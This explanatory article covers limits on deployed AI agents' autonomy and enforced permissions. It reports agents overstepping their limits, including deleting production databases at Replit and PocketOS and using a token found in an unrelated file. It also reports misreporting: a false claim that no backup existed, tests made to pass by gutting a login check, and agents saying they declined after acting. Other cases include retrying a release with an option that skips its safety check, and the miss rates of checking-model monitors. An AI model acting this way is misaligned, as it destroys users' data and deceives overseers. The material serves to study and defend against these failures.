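# Limits on what deployed AI agents may do alone: production permissions and bounds on harm

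## What does it mean to limit an AI agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also send emails, edit files or pay invoices. An organisation limits an agent's autonomy by deciding which actions it may take without a person's approval. An action that takes effect before anyone has reviewed it is called an unsupervised action. The harm such an action can do depends largely on what the agent can reach. A wrong answer in a chat window can be ignored, but in July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database, removing records that a business was using.

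*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning, and the harness is the set of instructions and guardrails it works under. The tools are the services the model can use, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. Anthropic's example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The model reads the photographs and picks out the amounts, the harness might contain a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars, and the expense software is a tool. Without that software, the model could still read the receipts but could not file them.

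### The path of a tool call

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes that her delivery address is out of date. The shop's software sends the model her message, a list of available tools, and the format for requesting each one. The model replies with short structured text that names a tool for updating addresses and gives a customer number and the new address. This reply doesn't itself change the address, because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."

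The harness now extracts the tool's name and the details, and runs ordinary code written by the shop's programmers. That code contacts the customer database and presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, described the same idea, defining a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. The database checks the credential and overwrites the old address in the live system. The software then reports the result to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its final answer. Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, documents the same loop for a coding agent that must repair a failing test. The model requests to read two files, then run the test, then edit the code,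 and the developer's software carries out each request and returns the result.

The database will make any change that the credential allows, whether the model understood the customer, misread her message or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in it. To stop a bad call before it reaches the database, the shop can leave the tool off the model's list, or have the harness refuse the request or hold it for a person to review. It can also issue a credential that does not cover the operation, so that the database rejects the call.

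*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends giving an agent credentials tied to one task, rather than a standing credential that works for whatever it attempts. Each credential specifies the resource, the permitted operation, any bounds on values, the expiry date, the approval required and whether the agent may pass the credential on. If a credential only allowed an agent to update one customer's address, entering the wrong customer number would produce an error message and leave the other customer's record unchanged.

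Anthropic instead runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the customer's software receives the response. In those cases, a check in the customer's harness comes too late to prevent the call, so the customer has to decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

### Action space and autonomy

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates two things that the word "autonomy" often runs together. An agent's action space is everything it is able to do with the tools and credentials it can reach. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's approval. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

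| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files in a directory; needs approval to read any of them; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

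The owner of the agent at the bottom right could narrow its action space by removing its web access and all write access. The agent would still look for faults without asking anyone, so its autonomy would be unchanged. To limit its autonomy, the owner could require a person's approval at each step, even if the agent kept all its tools.

IMDA lists an agent's access and the scope of its actions among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and its autonomy among those that determine how likely one is. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, however badly the model reasons, though it may still leak what it reads. An agent with write access and a human approver can corrupt the database if the approver accepts a bad request. Narrowing the range of actions is therefore a firmer protection than requiring approval, but it also limits the agent's usefulness more,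 because an agent without write access can diagnose a fault but not repair it.

Other publications make the same distinction in different terms. The World Economic Forum (2025) uses "authority" for what IMDA calls action space, and gives the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of a machine with little authority and a medium degree of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses the term "agency". It contrasts an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. Both publications treat autonomy as something designers choose. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

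Users also choose how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Turning approvals off gives the agent no new tools or credentials, so these users increased only its autonomy. Experienced users seem to have kept watching the agent, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

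The action space is harder to define for what IMDA calls a computer use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. That single tool covers anything a person could do by clicking and typing. The changes such an agent can make depend largely on which accounts the browser is logged in to.

### Development, staging and production

Companies that write software usually run more than one copy of it. Programmers build and try new versions in a development environment, a separate copy where mistakes do little harm. They run final tests in staging, the copy closest to production. Production is the live systems and data that customers or the business depend on. A programmer who deletes a table of invented customers in development loses a few minutes, but the same command in production deletes real customers' records. A sandbox is an enclosed computing environment meant to keep an agent's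 actions from affecting anything outside it. An agent might use one to run code it has just written.

Organisations set these boundaries for human programmers decades before anyone deployed a language model. In 1993 the audit office of the US Congress, the GAO, reported in *IRS Information Systems* that the federal tax agency could not ensure it was running only authorised versions of its programs, so programmers could introduce unauthorised changes, by accident or on purpose. By 2000 the international standard *Information technology — Code of practice for information security management* had a clause on separating development from operational facilities.

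The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a one-page rule for the computer systems of a US state, restricts developers' access to production to keep that environment stable and controlled and to reduce the risk of inadvertent or unauthorised changes. It either prohibits access or limits it to troubleshooting, with all activity recorded. It also requires different passwords for development and production, and a set procedure for moving software between them.

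These restrictions depended on the system at risk and did not assume that programmers were incompetent or dishonest, so a trusted programmer could do almost anything in one place and almost nothing in the other. The same reasoning applies to agents, but Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that technical access was never the only thing restraining human insiders. An employee who is able and formally authorised to do something may still hold back because it looks wrong in the circumstances or could cost them their job. Software has no straightforward equivalent. If Shajari is right, technical boundaries have to provide restraint for agents that professional judgement partly provided for people.

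### The vocabulary of limits

Five further terms recur in discussions of what an agent may do alone, and a hotel offers an everyday version of each.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. A hotel follows this rule when it gives a cleaner a key card that opens only the rooms on that day's list. IMDA's example is a coding assistant that may not need broad web search because it already has up-to-date software documentation.

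The blast radius is everything one mistake or compromise can affect before someone has to grant a new permission. A thief who finds a hotel cleaner's lost key card can enter a dozen rooms, while one who finds the manager's master key can enter all of them. The size of the blast radius doesn't depend on how careful the key's holder was. Least privilege is the usual way to keep it small.

Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. A cleaner who moves a guest's suitcase can move it back, but can't recover papers thrown away from the desk once the rubbish lorry has left. For agents, IMDA contrasts a meeting, which is easy to reschedule, with an email to someone outside the organisation. Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, the company judged that 0.8% (about 8,000) were irreversible, 73%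 had a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls one at a time and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

An approval gate blocks an action until a person or a separate system permits it. At the hotel's front desk, the clerk cannot pay out a refund from the till until the manager turns a key. If the clerk could open the till anyway and leave the manager a note, the hotel would have no gate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible.

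An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model decides. An instruction in the model's prompt (the text that tells it how to behave) works only if the model follows it. IMDA advises organisations to set access controls so that an agent cannot call a tool, rather than tell the agent not to use it.

### Three questions about one agent

People who ask whether an agent is "allowed" to delete something may be asking whether its tools and credentials make that possible, whether its instructions permit it, or whether it tends to do so in practice.

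Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with a case in which an agent has access to do more than it was asked to do. Emily asks the agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages she could archive or delete. It returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Its access allowed this, but her instructions covered only suggestions. The deleted emails were promotions, and she has lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues hold that something has still gone wrong, because an agent that acts for someone is supposed to stay within the scope that person gave it, whether or not harm follows.

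Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. An engineer can learn what an agent is able to do by inspecting its tools and credentials and attempting the actions that ought to fail. Someone has to read the agent's instructions to learn what they permit, and Zhang and colleagues stress that instructions in ordinary language are often ambiguous. Researchers have to run the agent many times and count what it does to learn how it tends to behave. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible in their tests. If access controls had blocked it, the experiment would have measured the controls and revealed little about the agent's conduct.

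A company can mistake an agent's instructions or track record for limits on what it can do. It may write "never touch the production database" in the prompt and conclude that the agent can't reach the database. Discussing an incident in which live data and backups were both exposed, Jarmak argues that the blast radius depends on what the agent can effectively do, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it. Similarly, a thousand runs without a deletion are some evidence of how an agent tends to behave, but if its credential permits deletion, it can still delete everything that credential covers on the next run.

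People who work with these tools also want to separate what the user asks for from what the agent is allowed to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, concludes that a permission system should make this separation and that its boundaries should still hold after the agent revises its plan.

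## What has gone wrong when agents could reach live systems?

In the accidents with the fullest public accounts, an agent doing ordinary work met an obstacle, changed its plan and sent a destructive command to a system that accepted it. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost data and the companies whose products they were using. Both have reasons to put the blame elsewhere, but their accounts mostly agree on how the accidents happened.

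### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, where a user describes an app in ordinary language and the company's agent writes the code. The app held profiles of executives and companies. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody, including the agent, was to change anything. By SaaStr's count, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

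During the freeze, the agent's database queries came back empty, and it ran a command called `npm run db:push`. The agent admitted this afterwards, according to the German technology site heise online's description of Lemkin's screenshots. Commands with names like that usually change a database's tables to match the structure written in the code. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post for the database toolmaker Prisma, explains that such commands are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits. Lemkin lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

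The agent needed no special credential to do this. At the time, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, so the connection the agent used to build the app also gave it access to the live records. Lemkin's team had not realised this. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, and SaaStr says Replit's design gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But a backup existed, and Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. He said the app was a demonstration, although the records in it were real. According to heise online, he lost around 100 hours of work. Headlines about a destroyed company database had suggested a much larger loss.

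The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many reports repeated the word. That explanation deserves little weight, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it matches the cause. This agent had also wrongly stated, just as confidently, that no backup existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, every app has separate development and production databases. The agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Its changes to the structure of the development database can still reach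 production, but only if the user approves them when publishing the app.

Under Replit's older system, a user who copied an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while his company was still trying to recover.

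The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed permission from Railway to do that, so it searched for an API token (a credential that programs use to send requests to a service) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

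Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the software. He says Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete storage, and that he would never have kept it in a file if he had known. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reported.

Railway disputes one part of Crane's account, the claim that every Railway token carries full power and that users cannot narrow it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available, covering everything in the account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the narrower tokens he lists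 limit the holder to one workspace, project or environment, and he doesn't describe any that would permit changes to domains but forbid deletions. A token for staging alone would have protected the live volume, but a token for managing production domains might well not have.

No other safeguard blocked or delayed the deletion. Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case users changed their minds, but the older route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway also stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too. Crane could find only a three-month-old backup to restore from.

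The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Crane announced on the Sunday that the company had recovered his data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Yet Crane wrote in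 his first post that he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. Most of the outage therefore seems to have passed before anyone at Railway started the restoration.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every method of deletion and to the backups. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer to the person creating it.

### A live database in a disposable slot, July 2026

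The only evidence for the third case is one developer's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a Reddit post from late July by the user Alone_Ad_3375, who had decided to try Claude Code. The developer wrote that Claude Code wiped the entire database within ten minutes, and that older, weaker models had never done so on the same project.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), in Russian, gives the fullest technical account. The developer, who was reworking a website's comparison pages, connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure without asking. Unlike Crane and Lemkin, this developer had knowingly given the agent access to production.

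The agent deleted the data indirectly. Programmers change a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. To work out what a database should look like, the agent's version of Prisma replays all past migrations in a disposable copy called a shadow database. Prisma empties this copy at the start of every run without asking, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. Prisma normally creates the copy itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so their users have to create one and supply its address. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure and supplied the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

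Prisma emptied the database and started to rebuild the tables from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, the user accounts and the reviews. The tables for blog posts and API keys were lost entirely because the old migrations had never included them.

According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live environment with a test one. The published details fit that explanation, but they also fit one in which the agent recognized that the database was live but not that Prisma would empty it. A clearer label on the database would have helped only if the agent had confused the two environments.

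In this case, the agent itself reported the damage. It wrote that it had to stop and check for harm, then told the developer that the database was gone and that the agent was to blame. The site was a personal project. The developer had to rebuild much of it but restored most of the content from backups and other sources.

Madden's post for Prisma appeared two days after the incident and seems to refer to it. He argues that such cases "aren't really agent failures" but tool failures, and says that the new version, Prisma 8, has no shadow database. He has a product to promote, but his description of the trap is candid about his company's earlier design. He concedes that no tool can stop a process holding the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

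All three agents ran on Claude models, which may only reflect how many programmers use them. In *Critical Bug Report*, posted on Google's developer forum, a user describes a similar loss with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent was investigating a problem with an administrator's login and, by its own explanation, deleted every database table while trying to reset the password. The user had only a few active clients and had to recover their information by hand.

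### Cyera's collection of cases

Three detailed stories can show how an accident happens but not which kinds are common. The largest published attempt to find out comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security software. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They drew on the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), safety research, the security press and online threads where programmers discuss failures. They used a series of prompts to have Claude Opus 4.7 clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand.

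They were left with 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. The published breakdown by type of harm is as follows:

| Type of harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data, files, code or cloud resources | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards, or an agent taking more privileges than it had | 59 |
| Services or physical operations disrupted | 30 |
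| Hidden damage, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

Deletions are the largest group, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of them to coding agents that could act without a confirmation step. In the cases of lost money, an agent repeats a paid operation in a loop that nobody stops. One coding agent ran up a $4,200 bill in three hours this way.

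The groups add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some cases may belong to more than one group, or the breakdown may cover a different set. The study's criteria for including cases are also loose. They describe the 188 cases as involving corporate production environments, but their examples include a user's personal Windows drive and a transfer between two of one person's cryptocurrency wallets. Another example is a retailer's customer-service system that left records in a publicly accessible database, a long-standing kind of security lapse that can happen without an agent. Three examples involve a runaway loop that cost exactly $47,000. These may be separate incidents, as Halamish and Tokarev say, but because the sums are identical, the study may include one much-retold story more than once.

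Their summary of the PocketOS case also says that some recent data was permanently lost, but by the time they published, Crane and Railway had both been saying for a month that the data had been restored. Readers can check that case because it was famous, but most of the others are harder to check.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents in businesses. This is plausible, but wider interest in such stories would also produce more reports, and the collection doesn't show how much each contributed. They suspect that many incidents never become public, particularly leaked secrets and permissions that an agent quietly changed, since a company can often reverse these without telling anyone.

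The collection of 188 cases is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of times that agents worked on live systems without doing harm, which nobody has counted. The 188 cases would be alarming among a few thousand deployments but reassuring among hundreds of millions of sessions. Cyera also has a commercial interest in readers finding the number alarming. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) opens with OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked another company, and is part of a series promoting the launch of Cyera's Agent Guardian product.

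### What the cases have in common

None of the three tasks required deleting live data. Each agent was trying to get past a mismatch. Abdelwahab said the PocketOS agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and that description also fits Lemkin's agent. The July agent may not have identified its command as a deletion. The command was nominally a comparison, and the one Lemkin's agent ran has a name that suggests an update. A safeguard that searched commands for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have caught the PocketOS request but could have missed the other two.

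In every case, work that belonged in development or staging could reach production. At Replit, development and production shared a database. At PocketOS, the agent could read a file containing a valid production token, and nothing in its request showed Railway that it came from a staging task. The July developer gave the agent a production credential directly. Madden mentions another agent that dropped 87 tables after being asked to change a single field. A settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool could not detect this.

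Crane and Lemkin had also misjudged what their agents could do. Lemkin did not know that the databases were actually one database, and Crane did not know what his token permitted or that the agent would find it. A list of the tools and accounts that either man had deliberately given his agent would have looked harmless. Crane's list would have left out the token, and a working programmer's files can hold many credentials like it.

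The people involved disagree about who was at fault. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, Madden blames database tools in general, and Antipov mostly blames the access that the developer granted. A separate database would have been enough to prevent Lemkin's loss, and a token that could not delete storage would have been enough to prevent Crane's. In the July case, a read-only credential would have stopped the reset, but the developer wanted the agent to make repairs, so the agent needed a separate copy that it could safely change. None of these fixes would have depended on a better model, although a more careful one might have avoided the mistakes.

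Recovery depended on copies that the destructive command had not reached. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the data they were meant to protect, and the company was saved by off-site copies that Crane apparently did not know about. Madden also cites an agent that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots. Lemkin had a working backup, but he could have lost his data because the agent told him there wasn't one. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

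Having a person nearby did not help much either. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer, watching, when the PocketOS agent made its request. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane began to understand what had happened when texts arrived saying systems were going down.

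## Do agents keep to limits that exist only as instructions?

Lemkin's code freeze existed only in his instructions, and the agent broke it. Researchers have built simulated tasks to find out how often this happens. In these tasks, no software stops an agent from going beyond what its user allowed. Agents stay within their limits in most runs, but no model does so reliably.

### How often agents overstep

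The broadest measurement is AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. They collected 44 real cases, drawn from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers, in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the instruction. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

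Zhang and colleagues turned the 44 cases into working tasks, then made 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each of the 286 tasks could be finished without overstepping. They ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, according to a judging model that agreed with a human reviewer on 97 runs out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least often, in 10.5% of its runs, and GLM 5.3 most often, in 26.6%.

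Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% rate of overstepping applies only to tasks that tempt the agent to exceed its authority. Every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task puts some pressure on the agent, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious text planted by an outsider. Everyday work presumably contains fewer temptations, so the design doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The rate could be too low even for tempting tasks, because the judge looked only for actions listed in advance. Runs ended after 35 turns, so the test provides little evidence about jobs that last for hours.

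The tasks also contained no warning against the forbidden action. AuthorizationBench therefore measures how well agents infer a limit from an ordinary request, rather than how well they obey an explicit prohibition.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Across the 24 configurations, the completion rate and the overstepping rate were uncorrelated. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but overstepped far more often. A company that checks only whether the agent finished the job would miss the oversteps that occurred in 19.1% of completed runs.

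More reasoning didn't help overall either, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, going from 16.2% to 19.6%.

In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped their limits more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). This may be because developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas a shortcut or a colleague's friendly suggestion looks like part of the job. A defence that only screens for attackers would miss much of this behaviour.

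Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. A task with an obvious boundary might prompt both a question and restraint. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, but tasks within one field still differ. The timing also makes a simple causal explanation less likely, because in 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked something, it asked nothing until after the first overstep. The simulated user also always answered and always refused anything out of scope, which real users don't always do.

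### Does it help to state the limit?

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether coding agents stay within what a request authorises. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a file marked in advance as sensitive. One scenario asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four coding products tested deleted the credentials.

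A pilot study tested Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. With the model GLM-4.6, the agent never overstepped when the paragraph was present, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it was absent. With each of two other models, the agent overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the paragraph was present. Without it, the rate rose to 15.8% for one model and 21.1% for the other.

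The effect shrank in the main test, which had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The scenarios also varied in wording, files and distractions. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. The figures for MiniMax-M2.7 were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Qu and colleagues regard the pilot as an upper bound because they picked its tasks by hand. In one run of the main test, an agent deleted a file marked "do not delete".

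The absolute rates are probably somewhat overstated. When human reviewers checked 50 runs, they confirmed 19 of the 25 oversteps that the automatic rules had flagged, and all six false alarms came from one category of task.

The harness mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness, although approval prompts were off in both. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. Yet *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found that OpenHands with GLM-5 was the worst of 20 combinations of harness and model, at 57.2%. The overall rate was 19.51%, but this is not a base rate, because the software steered each agent towards the scenarios in which it most often overstepped. These results suggest that no harness is safe with every model, and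 that an organisation should test the exact combination it plans to use.

### Acting before noticing a reason to stop

Some instructions become unsafe to follow partway through the work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it acts in the first and holds back in the second. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back in only 59.1% of the others. Developers have since released stronger models, but among those tested, models that were better at doing the tasks were no more likely to hold back when they should.

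Some of the worst failures came from the order in which agents took steps. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user without a flight. Agents also showed no more restraint when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

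Agents made most of these mistakes despite having the information they needed to avoid them. Where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign to the agent. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then told the user that it had declined, so a user who relied on its report would have no reason to look for damage.

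Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account. The transfers failed only because the account didn't hold enough money, a limit that didn't depend on the models' judgement.

### Why instructions fail

Many instructions leave their scope open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a piece of software. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both interpretations were reasonable, but a person would probably have checked first because the actions were destructive.

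A clear instruction can also disappear during a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session nears that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks whose opening message set three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what not to touch as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to recover its progress, but a rule given in conversation may not be written down anywhere else.

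In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary left out a user's condition on cleaning up an inbox, and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one set of tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints, but most survived when a separate step extracted and pinned them. Pinning is a partial remedy, because the model may still not follow a rule that stays in its context.

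The third cause is a conflict between the limit and the goal. Qu and colleagues told an agent that a test was failing with the message "unauthorized" and asked it to make the test pass. The agent replaced the substance of the login check with a comment and reported the problem fixed. In a case Anthropic describes, an agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In such cases the goal is specific and the agent can tell when it has met it, while the limit is often general or unstated. Breaking the limit may also be the quickest way to finish.

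### A second model that checks actions

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Routine actions, such as reading files, skip this review. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders any action the first one flagged.

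Anthropic tested the system on 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions. The system missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Because the sample of overeager actions was so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick pass alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would have interrupted users often.

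In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy proposed code changes, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Vague instructions can therefore mislead the checking model as well as the agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later study in which auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, while paid human testers caught 13.6%. Planted commands are probably easier to recognise than plausible ones that an agent improvises. Anthropic has since added "hard deny" categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, which the checking model should refuse even if the user asks. The model no longer has to judge whether the user consented to these actions, but it still has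 to recognise them. Anthropic, which sells the product, still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### The case for instructions

An instruction can be written in one sentence and works with any tool, but enforcing a limit takes engineering. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

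Instructions can also express distinctions that access controls can't. Emily wanted the agent to suggest emails to delete, and presumably wanted it to delete the ones she then chose. A credential that permits deletion covers the messages she hasn't approved as well as those she has. Enforcing the difference would require a system that records her approval of each message. For limits such as "don't contact this customer while the complaint is open", an instruction may be the only practical option.

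There is evidence that instructions make agents overstep less often, but it is uneven. Qu and colleagues found a large drop in their pilot and a small, uncertain one in their main test, from 14.4% to 11.8%. Even the small drop would justify adding a sentence of instruction, since it would mean 26 fewer oversteps over 1,000 tempting tasks, though 118 would remain.

Clear instructions also make a checking model more useful. Anthropic tried a version that received the agent's actions but not the user's messages. This version missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

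### What each layer can be relied on for

| | Instruction | Checking model | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What decides** | The agent's own model | A second model | A fixed rule in other software |
| **What it can take into account** | Anything a person can put into words | The user's messages and the proposed action | Only what the software can test, such as the account, operation or amount |
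| **How it fails** | Overstepping in 10–12% of tempting tasks with explicit limits, in two configurations tested by Qu and colleagues | Missing 17% of real overeager actions, in a small test by Anthropic | Leaving a route uncovered, such as a stray credential |
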